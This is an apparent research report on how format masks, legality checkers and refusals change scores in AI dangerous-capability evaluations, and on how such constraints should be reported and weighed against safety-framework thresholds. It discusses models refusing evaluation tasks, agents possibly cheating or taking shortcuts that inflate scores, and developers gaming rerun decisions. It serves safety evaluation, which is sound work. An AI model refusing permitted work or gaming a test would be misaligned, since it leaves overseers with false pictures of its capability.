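GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON. The rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model also varied markedly between formats, while those for Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 72B varied less. The paper finds no straightforward reason for the difference between models.

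GPT-4o's gap has at least two possible explanations. Shell commands are full of quotation marks and backslashes, which have to be escaped in JSON, so the harness may have rejected more of the JSON commands. Or the format may have changed which commands GPT-4o tried, much as asking for JSON changes how models reason about mathematics. A mask would help with rejected commands but wouldn't keep GPT-4o from choosing worse ones, and the paper doesn't describe using one. An evaluator with the logs could separate the two explanations by counting the rejected commands in each format.

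3CB deals with the problem by counting a model as capable of a challenge if it succeeds in any attempt with any set-up, on the reasoning that a well-resourced attacker would find a set-up at least as good. This protects against a bad choice of format, but it also favours models that get more attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts in one format will produce at least one success 40% of the time, and ten attempts in each of three formats will do so 79% of the time. The number of runs per model and challenge in 3CB ranged from 10 to 228. Extra attempts don't weaken a claim that a model *can* complete a challenge, since a model won't guess a flag by luck, but a comparison between two models requires the same number of attempts for each.

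### Malformed, missing and useless tool calls

UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* reports a negligible number of logged tool-call parsing errors in a larger and more recent set of cyber tests. The tests covered nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025, which the paper identifies only by codes such as B4. Each model attempted each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times, for a total of 6,390 transcripts.

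The transcripts had other faults that a check for malformed calls would have missed.

| Fault | What UK AISI found | Would enforcing the tool schema fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | Negligible | Yes, but there was almost nothing to fix |
| Message with no call | Three models called a tool in under 75% of their messages | No, since a schema governs only the content of a call |
| Valid call with useless content | B4 used the flag-submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts | No |

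When a message contained no tool call, the harness told the model to continue. These reminders used tokens and filled the model's context, which may have lowered its performance further. Some models tended to omit calls when they wrote long messages summarising their progress, asking for help or declaring the task impossible. UK AISI thinks better prompts might have raised the rate of tool calls, but it didn't rerun the tests, so the effect on the number of solved tasks is unknown.

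The invalid-output rate can miss refusals. Many of B4's calls contained a refusal in the field meant for a flag. The field accepted any text, so these calls were well formed.

There is very little direct evidence of how masks affect scores in dangerous-capability tests. None of these three studies compared the same agent with and without a mask. The o1 test changed prompts and error handling together, 3CB changed the format, and UK AISI counted faults without repairing them. Evaluators therefore have to measure a mask's effect on a cyber or biology score themselves.

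The nearest substitute is a test on harmless questions, such as the GPQA science questions that Lee and colleagues used. Their six open-weight models lost about 7 points on average on GPQA when the prompt asked for JSON, and enforcing the JSON lowered scores by less than another half point. Only 7 of the 48 comparisons on GPQA were statistically significant, against 41 of 48 on MATH-500, but GPQA has only 198 questions, so a loss of the same size is harder to detect. These figures are a reasonable first guess for written science questions. They are weak evidence about an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, where one early error can change everything that follows.

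### Hazardous-knowledge questions and their options

Question-and-answer tests avoid most of the problems with tool calls, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically. WMDP, a widely used benchmark of this kind, includes 1,987 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a proxy for dangerous cyber skills. Evaluators can score them in either of the ways used for MMLU. If they compare option probabilities, the invalid-output rate is always zero.

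Multiple-choice options can also help the model find the answer. US AISI measured this effect in its test of o1, using LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Staff took five groups of 40 questions about DNA and protein sequences, each with one unambiguous answer, and removed the options. In four groups, o1 and the other models generally scored lower without them. In the fifth, which asked for a small count, o1 and several others did about equally well either way. Staff who read the logs suggested that this task was already so narrow that a list of answers added little.

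Many of o1's wrong answers in the open version were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379. In the multiple-choice version, a model that calculated 380 could have picked 379 as the closest option, so some slightly wrong calculations were probably marked correct. The open version counted such answers as wrong, although an error of one in 379 may be acceptable in practice. An evaluator can report both the share of exact answers and the share within a tolerance, provided a subject expert sets the tolerance before seeing the results.

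Removing the options changed both the prompt and the range of permitted answers, so the comparison measures their combined effect. An evaluator could separate the two effects by showing the options but letting the model reply freely. Any further gain from requiring a listed option would then come from the restriction, since the model would see the list either way.

US AISI's main runs also required the models to answer every question. The human experts had been allowed to answer "insufficient information", so US AISI scored each question they skipped at the success rate of a random guess. When US AISI gave the models the same option, they attempted fewer questions than the humans and were still less accurate on those they attempted. The main-run scores therefore include some guesses that the models would otherwise have withheld.

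A low multiple-choice score is better evidence than a high one because the answer options help the model. Once the evaluator has ruled out refusals and formatting faults, a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge, while one that scores high may know the subject or may be good at eliminating wrong answers. US AISI similarly treats such benchmarks as a preliminary indication, most useful when they expose large gaps in knowledge. It recommends open-ended questions and laboratory studies with human participants once a model reaches expert level.

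### Which failures an evaluator should repair

Evaluators have to choose which of a model's failures to repair, because repairing them all would make any model look dangerous, while repairing none would make a capable model look safe if it habitually misformatted its output. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, offers guidelines (2024) for making this choice.

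METR calls a failure **spurious** if it has little to do with underlying ability and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Its examples include bugs in the agent's code, attempts to use tools that don't exist and failure to follow simple formatting instructions. A **real** failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR also recognises **tradeoffs**, where a fix for one task may cause problems on others. For example, an agent might check every step until it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would produce careless errors on other tasks.

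An evaluator who finds a spurious failure in the final test may fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake by hand and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is by far the most generous option, because a model whose unreadable command ended the run at step 10 might still have failed at step 30 for lack of skill. Adding a mask is a form of the first option, and it is less generous because the model still has to finish the task.

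To judge whether a failure of this sort is spurious, METR asks whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and whether the same mistake keeps recurring in the same direction. A missing bracket clearly counts as spurious, and format constraints usually repair such failures. A call to a nonexistent tool also counts, and a schema can prevent it by listing the tools that exist. But METR classes ignorance of task-specific facts as a real failure, which validity constraints can hide. For example, if a schema listed only the file that contains the flag, it would supply such a fact, and the higher score would partly reflect the schema author's knowledge.

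Some malformed outputs are hard to classify because they are symptoms of another failure. A model that has lost track of a long task may start producing broken JSON, and a mask would then make its commands readable without making them less confused. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that its method can overestimate a model if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. METR also describes its categories as informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment.

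A developer who can choose what to repair can also manipulate the result. Under METR's guidelines, decisions to exclude or rerun attempts should never lower the total score, and a significantly lower score after such decisions is evidence of gaming. METR also recommends that a third party read the transcripts of the failed runs and check the reason given for each.

### Adding a constrained run to an elicitation protocol

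Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full capability. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The protocol is a checklist that has researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and look for "egregious failures" to fix. They also guard against leaks from the test data and report the techniques that didn't work.

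In the pilot stage of this protocol, constraining the output with a format mask is one possible fix for an egregious failure. In the main experiment, the mask is a technique to compare with the baseline, and nothing else should differ between the two conditions.

The protocol also uses elicitation to model what attackers with different skills and resources could achieve, which helps evaluators choose a realistic constraint. Anyone with access to a commercial interface or a free decoding engine can enforce a JSON schema, so evaluators can reasonably assume that even an attacker with little skill could use a format mask. Writing a program that computes which actions are valid in a particular system requires programming skill and knowledge of the subject, so a score obtained with such a program shouldn't be used to estimate what a novice could do with the model.

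In practice, the constrained run takes four steps:

1. **Log the invalid outputs.** Save each raw reply before any parser or repair function touches it. Count malformed calls, messages without a call, and whole runs that contain at least one malformed call.
2. **Repair or constrain.** If the prompt describes the format wrongly or the parser rejects usable commands, fix that first. If the model still makes formatting errors, add a mask that enforces only the format. Make these decisions on development tasks.
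3. **Rerun the test** with the mask off and on, using the same prompts, time limits and number of attempts.
4. **Read the rescued runs**, those that failed after an invalid output and succeeded with the mask.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of 40 tasks without a mask, and the evaluator sorts the 400 attempts like this:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Solved, with every call valid | 110 |
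| Solved despite an invalid call | 10 |
| Failed after an invalid call | 50 |
| Refused | 40 |
| Failed for another reason | 190 |

The agent succeeded in 120 attempts, or 30%. A mask that blocks only invalid calls can affect only the 60 attempts that contained one. On average, it could add at most 50 successes (12.5 points) or, if it steered the agent badly, remove up to 10 (2.5 points). The log is therefore enough to rule out formatting as the cause of most failures.

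To save money, the evaluator reruns only the 50 failures with the mask on, and 20 succeed, which would raise the score to 35%. Some of that gain comes from the second try, because any agent that acts partly at random will solve some tasks when it repeats them. When the evaluator reruns the same 50 without the mask, 12 succeed, so the mask accounts for about 8 successes, or 2 points. Rerunning all 400 attempts both with and without the mask costs more, but it avoids this error and also reveals any successes that the mask turns into failures.

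Reading the rescued runs shows how the mask helped. A rescue is good if the model had already chosen a sensible command and the mask corrected its punctuation. It is doubtful if the model was about to name a nonexistent tool or file and the mask left only the right one. The reader should also check that the run ended in a proper solution. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise looking closely at successes with suspiciously few steps, which may come from an unintended shortcut, and at runs that hit a limit or a tool error.

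### Refusal and inability

Output constraints can also suppress refusals, so an evaluator must score refusal and inability separately. The 30% score in the example above counts the 40 refusals as failures. Excluding them gives 120 successes in 360 attempts, or 33%. Neither figure shows whether the agent could have solved the tasks it refused, and those tasks may differ from the rest.

The gap between measured and actual capability can be much larger when a model refuses tasks. B4 refused in at least 30% of its attempts, and UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't tried. 3CB reports a similar problem with OpenAI's o1 models, whose safety filters hid their true ability. METR classes both refusals and formatting errors as spurious failures because they reveal little about what a model can do.

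Counting refusals is harder than counting malformed calls, because a refusal has no fixed form. Dubois and colleagues investigated an unexpectedly low score on Cybench and found that in several runs the agent had declined key steps, often calling them too dangerous, or had stopped partway through. They searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed clear refusals that were worded differently, especially those from different generations of models. Keyword searches can also match text that isn't a refusal. In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, many of the models' apologies were for their lack of ability.

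A second language model can label the transcripts more accurately, though its labels also need checking. UK AISI's scanner was more reliable when it read one message at a time than when it read whole transcripts, and staff checked samples of its positive and negative labels. An evaluator comparing constrained and unconstrained runs should label both sets of transcripts in the same way. If their refusal rates differ, the change in score no longer reflects only the repaired format.

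## Reporting output constraints

An evaluator who has run a test with and without a constraint has to decide what to report. They could disclose every setting, run all models in one standard set-up, or publish only the best score.

Published results usually omit even basic settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or the token limit. They also compared scores from seven sources on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For 82 of 172 models, the sources differed by more than 5 points. QwQ-32B scored 76.4 on one leaderboard and 12.0 on another. Different prompts, answer extraction or score scales could each cause such a gap, and readers can't tell which did from the scores alone.

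### Disclosing every setting

Minor settings can have large effects, which is a reason to disclose them all. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy differed between two serving engines, and wants reports to identify the model checkpoint, tokenizer, decoding engine, schema, hardware and any patches to the engine. Another evaluator can use that list to repeat the run.

A harness may have hundreds of settings, and a report that listed them all would be hard to use. Reuel and colleagues point out that few people have adopted earlier documentation schemes, which required evaluators to fill in new forms by hand. Software can do much of this work. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a converter for Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, that copies the available tools, limits and retry settings from Inspect's logs into a standard record. An evaluator can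 therefore publish the complete configuration as a file and describe in the report only the few settings most likely to have changed the score.

An output constraint is one of the few settings worth reporting because it can make some answers impossible, including correct ones. Its possible effect is also easy to bound using the invalid-output rate, while there is no comparable bound for settings such as temperature.

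If a strong model almost never breaks the required format, the developer can disclose this in one line. With greedy decoding, if two in 1,000 unconstrained outputs are invalid, a mask could change the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the developer has to measure the rate on the test in question, since it can differ greatly between tests of the same skill, as it did between well-known and random chess positions. For long tasks, the relevant rate is the share of runs spoiled by an invalid output.

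### One standard set-up for every model

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, shows both the appeal and the drawback of testing every model with the same set-up. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, originally gave every model the same system prompt and no custom harness. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, excluding the human intelligence that goes into a task-specific system. One result supported this choice. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

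*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the standard harness put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

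OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later found that the harness had a large effect in its own runs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize decided to report and label both conditions from then on.

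ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026. That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's testing policy describes only two conditions for this benchmark, so the adapted set-up was presumably the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize describes the adapter as changing what the model can remember and mentions no restriction on which tokens it may write, so the 29.7-point gap is not evidence about constrained decoding.

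It is still a useful precedent for reporting. The *Results* table has one column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on the standard harness and 99.95% for GPT-6 with the adapter. A reader who didn't know that the setups differed would credit GPT-6 with a gain of 92 points, when the gain on the standard harness was about 55.

Applying the same constraint to every model can be just as unequal. If a mathematics benchmark had required an XML mask for every model, its scores would have greatly understated GPT-5.4-nano's ability but not GPT-5-nano's. Evaluators can avoid this by testing each model with both the standard set-up and one that suits it, and publishing both scores with labels. If the two set-ups differ only in a mask, the second may need little extra computation, since under greedy decoding only the questions with invalid answers need to be rerun.

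### Publishing only the best result

A safety team may care most about the best score, because it wants to know the most a model could help an attacker. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) agree that a maximum score may deserve extra weight, since even one dangerous answer could have serious consequences.

The best score from several set-ups is partly a result of luck. Suppose an evaluator tries five set-ups on a 200-question test, and the model's true accuracy is 50% in all five. Each measured score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 54%. The evaluator should therefore report how many set-ups they tried, or choose the best one on development questions and then run it on the real test.

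The best score may also depend on help that readers don't know about. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and execute code, and the model built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize says these results show "the combined performance of the model and its tools". A score obtained with a legality mask needs a similar label.

Publishing the best score is reasonable if the report also gives the unconstrained score and describes the help the model received. Similarly, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report results from alternative test conditions because researchers have an incentive to publish only the conditions that support their preferred conclusion.

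### Jericho's declared handicaps

Researchers who test agents on text adventures settled on a simple way to report this kind of help. *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019) introduced Jericho, a collection of games, including the 1980s game Zork, in which the player types commands like "open mailbox". The paper describes several optional "handicaps" that make the games easier, including a fixed random seed, which makes a game unfold the same way each time, and a list of valid actions.

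To make the list, Jericho takes command templates, such as "put ___ in ___", and fills them with the objects it has identified. It then saves the game, tries each command and keeps those that change the game world. The list gives an agent more information than a list of legal chess moves would, because it shows which commands will have an effect before the agent tries them. It also removes much of the difficulty. *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts the possible template commands in these games in millions.

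Later researchers continued to declare the handicaps. The 2020 paper does so under the heading "Jericho Handicaps and Configuration". *Eye of the Beholder* (2021) explains how its agents got their valid actions, lists the extra information they received about their inventory and surroundings, and matches the configuration of earlier work "for fair comparison". These declarations take only a few sentences and let readers compare agents that had the same help, but measuring how many points the help was worth requires a run without it.

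### What current standards ask for

Output constraints could fit into three current reporting schemes, but none clearly requires evaluators to disclose them.

| Scheme | Does it name decoding constraints? | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | No, but it implies them | "sampling/generation strategies" |
| Every Eval Ever | It lists no field for them, but has room for extra details | `generation_config`, `additional_details` |
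| NIST AI 800-2 draft | NIST's announcement doesn't mention them | "implementing and running evaluations" |

STREAM has 28 criteria for model reports, the documents in which developers publish their safety tests. One criterion requires a brief description of "sampling/generation strategies", with best-of-N sampling as the example. Full credit also requires sampling parameters such as temperature. A mask is part of how the model generates its answer, so a careful developer would include it, but another could list only the temperature and the number of samples and reasonably believe they had met the criterion.

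Another criterion covers the required answer format. A developer could meet it by writing "short answer in JSON" without saying whether software enforced the JSON. STREAM also calls for results under alternative test conditions, or a statement that the developer didn't test any. But according to a footnote, variations in sampling or generation strategy typically don't count, so comparing results with and without a mask might not satisfy this criterion. McCaslin and colleagues say they tried to replace vague questions with concrete ones. Adding "including any constrained decoding" to the item on generation strategies would serve that aim.

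Every Eval Ever is a shared data format and public collection of evaluation results. Reuel and colleagues list its generation settings as temperature, top-p and top-k (which both limit the tokens the sampler considers), and maximum tokens. Their list has no setting for a mask or grammar. The format also records the name and version of the serving engine. Evaluators can describe a mask under `additional_details`, which accepts any label and text, but if one writes "grammar" and another writes "guided decoding", a search for either label will miss the other's results.

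Batzner and colleagues add a field if at least one framework or publication already reports the information, most contributors consider it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expect others to be able to report it. Masks meet the first condition, since several studies have published scores with and without them. But a new field would help only if evaluators filled it in, and over 98% of the runs in the collection don't identify the company or platform that served the model. Some evaluators may have used their own servers, where that field doesn't apply, but many records come from papers and leaderboards that omit such details.

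**NIST AI 800-2**, a draft from the US standards agency, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The announcement doesn't mention output constraints. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to the draft for more on "scaffolding design", meaning the software around an agent. That could include masks and retry loops, but neither the announcement nor the NAAIMES document shows that the draft recommends reporting them.

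### A short disclosure record

An evaluator could add the nine items below to a model report or store them under `additional_details`. They describe the invented 200-task test from earlier, with an invented schema and engine.

| Item | Entry for the 200-task test | Can it be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Format constraint | Yes |
| Full grammar or schema | One required field, `answer`, which accepts any string; schema file attached | Usually |
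| Engine and version | XGrammar on vLLM, with both version numbers | Yes |
| Tokens covered | The final reply; reasoning unconstrained | Yes |
| Information used | None about individual tasks | Yes, at least in outline |
| Invalid-output rate | 30 of 200 without the mask (15%) | Yes |
| Retry limit | No retries in either run | Yes |
| Scoring rule | Exact match; invalid outputs count as wrong | Yes, without the answer key |
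| Scores | 104 of 200 without the mask (52%), 122 with it (61%) | Yes |

If the table doesn't fit, one sentence can give the most important facts: "The model scored 52% unconstrained and 61% with a JSON mask; 15% of unconstrained outputs were invalid." Ray also recommends reporting how many outputs are valid but wrong. Readers can work this out from the record, since 39% of the masked outputs were wrong and none were invalid.

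For a chess test with a legality mask, the evaluator would list the type as "validity constraint, recomputed each turn" and the information used as "the current position and the rules of chess". The evaluator would attach the program that lists the legal moves, because no single schema covers the whole game. The evaluator would also need to report two invalid-output rates, the share of moves that were illegal and the share of games that contained at least one illegal move. The scores should include the score of a random player under the same mask.

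Evaluators should write "none" if there was no constraint and "unknown" if they couldn't find out, for example because the provider doesn't disclose its settings. A blank could mean either. If they have only a constrained score, they should write "not measured" for the unconstrained score and explain why.

### Keeping hazardous details confidential

Developers may worry that disclosing output constraints would help people misuse a model. This is a weak reason to withhold an ordinary JSON schema, which anyone can write and enforce with free software, but a much better one when the constraint contains expert knowledge. A grammar that permits only working commands against a vulnerable system, or only workable steps in a hazardous laboratory procedure, could help an attacker directly. A schema that lists the options in a private test could also leak the test's questions, which a later model might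 train on.

STREAM already has a procedure for such cases. The developer leaves the sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as a national AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations, including these institutes.

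The outside assessor may need the full grammar, the code that computes any legality mask, the raw outputs and the answer key. The public record can still describe the constraint in general terms, for example "a list of valid commands, written by a security expert". Readers can learn almost nothing about how the constraint works from the invalid-output rate and the two scores, so the risk of misuse is seldom a good reason to withhold those figures.

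A developer can also publish a hash of the confidential grammar, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. The assessor can then confirm that the grammar they reviewed is the one the developer committed to. Batzner and colleagues already include hashes for files of individual results. Someone could guess the contents of a very short grammar and check the guess against the hash, so the developer should add a long random string to the file before calculating the hash.

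The assessor should state what they checked. At a minimum, they should confirm that the public description fits the grammar, that the grammar doesn't contain the answers, and that the two scores come from runs with the same prompts and scoring rule.

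## Judging a constrained score against a capability threshold

Suppose the invented 200-task test measures a dangerous ability, and its developer has decided to add safeguards if a model reaches 60%. The model scores 52% without a mask and 61% with one that enforces JSON. Without the mask, 15% of its outputs are invalid, so its score would be 67% if all of those had been correct answers. The developer has to decide which of these figures to compare with the 60% threshold.

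### What the frameworks require

The four main frameworks all define thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do, not by test scores, and developers choose their own tests and trigger scores. Other evidence can matter more than any score. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it judged in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the autonomy tests.

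Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For novel weapons, the concern is misuse by a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

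Anthropic's policy has no rule on elicitation, scaffolding or output format. It commits the company to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish the evidence in regular Risk Reports. Earlier versions were more specific. The 2023 policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation, and the 2024 version replaced this with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. That requirement would have covered a free JSON mask, but version 3.4 mentions it only in the changelog.

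OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds. The High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps "novice" actors with a basic relevant background, compared with what they could do using any tool available in 2021. OpenAI aims to test with the best available scaffolds and to approximate the high end of what misusers could get out of the model, given their expected access. A mask can reasonably count as part of a scaffold.

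OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model". OpenAI applied it that way in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had met the threshold because, "with the right tools and access", it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The wording may soon change. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

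Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds for early-warning tests, which are used to identify when a model may be about to reach one of these levels. The company tries to give models suitable scaffolding and other augmentations, so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with the models. Its first level for weapons of mass destruction is about a model helping actors with low to medium resources.

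The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories define their own risk tiers. They agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, to match what realistic misusers could elicit, and to match the scaffolding and tools the model is likely to have in use. They also add a safety margin for under-elicitation, a test's failure to bring out everything a model can do. One score may have to satisfy two of these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI.

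None of the four mentions constrained decoding by name, so the verdicts below are interpretations. Google and the EU can revise their 2025 texts, so a developer should check the current wording before relying on it.

| Framework | Does the wording cover a JSON mask? | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It neither includes nor excludes one | 61% is relevant evidence, but Anthropic has no duty to measure it |
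| OpenAI | Yes, as part of a scaffold that the misuser could use | 61% counts, so the model reaches the trigger |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as an augmentation that real systems are likely to have | 61% counts, so the model reaches the alert threshold |
| EU Code | Yes, under realistic elicitation and expected use | 61% counts; without a constrained run, the safety margin should allow for up to 67% |

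Even where the model reaches the trigger, the developer still has to judge whether it has the ability that the framework describes.

### Sampling error at 200 tasks

The constrained score is only two tasks above the trigger. With greedy decoding, a repeat run on the same tasks would give the same result, but the score could change with a different sample of 200 tasks. The standard error is about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 68% for the constrained score and 45% to 59% for the unconstrained one. A model whose true success rate was 55% would score 61% or more about one time in 20. The developer would need more than 9,000 tasks to distinguish 61% from 60%.

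The two intervals overlap, but the task-by-task results are strong evidence that the mask had an effect. Both runs used the same 200 tasks. The result was the same on 182 of them and changed from wrong to right on the other 18. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in 130,000 tries. A test that treated the runs as separate samples would ignore this pairing and find that a gap of 9 points or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

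A paired test such as McNemar's is stronger because it removes the variation between easy and hard tasks, which affects both runs equally. It also narrows the estimate of the mask's effect to between 5 and 13 points. In this example, no answer can get worse under the mask because decoding is greedy and scoring is strict. With sampling, some would. If 27 answers improved and 9 got worse, the net gain would still be 18 tasks, and the probability under the paired test of a split at least that uneven by chance would be about 0.4%.

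However, the paired test can only show that the mask raised the score. How uncertain we are that the model's true rate is above 60% still depends on the wider interval.

### Who could add the constraint

Anyone who has a model's weights can mask its tokens with free software, including every user of an open-weight model and anyone who steals the weights of a closed one. Anthropic's recommendations cover weight theft as well as misuse of its products, so a developer who follows them can't assume that people misusing a closed model will be limited to its public interface.

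Someone who uses a model through a provider's interface can constrain its output only with schemas the provider supports, or retry when the output is invalid. The mask in the example requires a single text field, which the main providers can enforce. If a provider removed that feature, the user could repeat each failed request. With 15% of outputs invalid, this would take about 1.2 attempts per task, assuming all tasks were equally prone to errors. Retries and masks can produce different scores, so the developer should test whichever one the misuser would have. Retries are easier for a provider to monitor because every rejected attempt passes through its servers.

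A legality mask is harder to obtain because it needs a program that can identify valid actions. Such programs exist for chess moves and for types in code. No general program can list which next steps would work in a laboratory procedure, because often the only way to find out is to do the experiment. Test designers can inspect the environment they built, which a misuser can't do. Jericho, for example, finds valid commands by saving the game and trying each one. An attacker can't save and restore someone else's system, though they may be able to practise on their own copy of the same software.

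A misuser might also have the model write the checker. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this for text-based games, but the games gave it immediate feedback on illegal moves. A compiler gives similar feedback within seconds, while a laboratory experiment may take weeks. A developer can test whether a misuser could build a checker this way by giving the model the feedback, time and budget the misuser would have.

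Some thresholds don't concern misuse by outsiders. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The people adding constraints would be Anthropic's own engineers, who have the weights, compilers and test suites. A type checker would therefore belong in that evaluation even if a novice could not set one up.

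### Whether the gain belongs to the model

The argument for counting scores obtained with a constraint that is easy to apply is that thresholds are meant to protect people from what someone could do with the model. If such a constraint turns failures into successes, a competent misuser will probably find it. A developer who reports only the unconstrained score is then relying on formatting errors, such as a missing bracket, to prevent misuse.

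One can argue against this that a score produced by the checker is weak evidence of the model's capability. The safeguards restrict access to the model, so if the checker accounts for most of the score, they don't restrict the main source of danger. The score may also fail to predict the model's performance on tasks that have no checker.

Format repair is the easiest case to judge, because a JSON grammar contains no information about the tasks. The model must have supplied the content of all 18 rescued answers. The objection about the checker is therefore very weak here, and the 61% is the better measure of what a misuser could achieve.

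When the checker follows the state of the task, the answer depends on how well someone could do with the checker alone. Suppose the 61% came from a mask that allowed only valid actions, and a program choosing at random from those actions scored 55%. A misuser with the checker would then gain just 6 points from the model. If the random program scored 2%, the model would account for nearly all of the score. The 61% would then be a fair estimate for any misuser who had the checker, but weak evidence about one who didn't.

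OpenAI's biology threshold supports this kind of comparison because it covers only what the model adds to the tools of 2021. A checker that existed then should be available in the runs both with and without the model. By this reasoning, the developer would use the 6-point gain rather than the 61%.

When a program completes the tasks without any help from the model, its score is evidence about the model only if the model wrote the program, as Flash did for some games. In that case, the score is evidence of the model's programming ability. A dangerous program written this way could be worse than a dangerous conversation, since people could copy it and run it even after the developer had restricted the model. The developer should therefore count the model's ability to write such a program if someone misusing the model could supply the feedback that the model had while writing it.

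### The two possible errors

A developer who relies on the 52% may miss a dangerous capability because some of the model's correct answers were malformed. The developer would then release the model with weaker safeguards, and most of the harm would fall on the public. If the weights are open, the developer can't undo the release, because people will already have downloaded copies.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N sampling (choosing the best of several answers). It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but began tracking such gaps systematically. Its policy page still lists the shortcoming (Anthropic, 2026).

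The opposite error is to trigger safeguards because a model scored well with help that a misuser would lack, such as a checker built from the test's answer key. The consequences depend on the framework. A model at OpenAI's High threshold for biology needs strong security controls, and it also needs safeguards against misuse before external release. At Critical, OpenAI's 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Less drastic measures are also burdensome. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put OpenAI's new monitoring at "about 20% of compute overhead".

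Anthropic has changed what it commits to do when a model reaches a capability threshold. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. At the threshold for known weapons, it plans to maintain access controls, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and a programme that pays people to find ways around these safeguards. The filters can also block legitimate researchers, so a false alarm can burden users as well as Anthropic.

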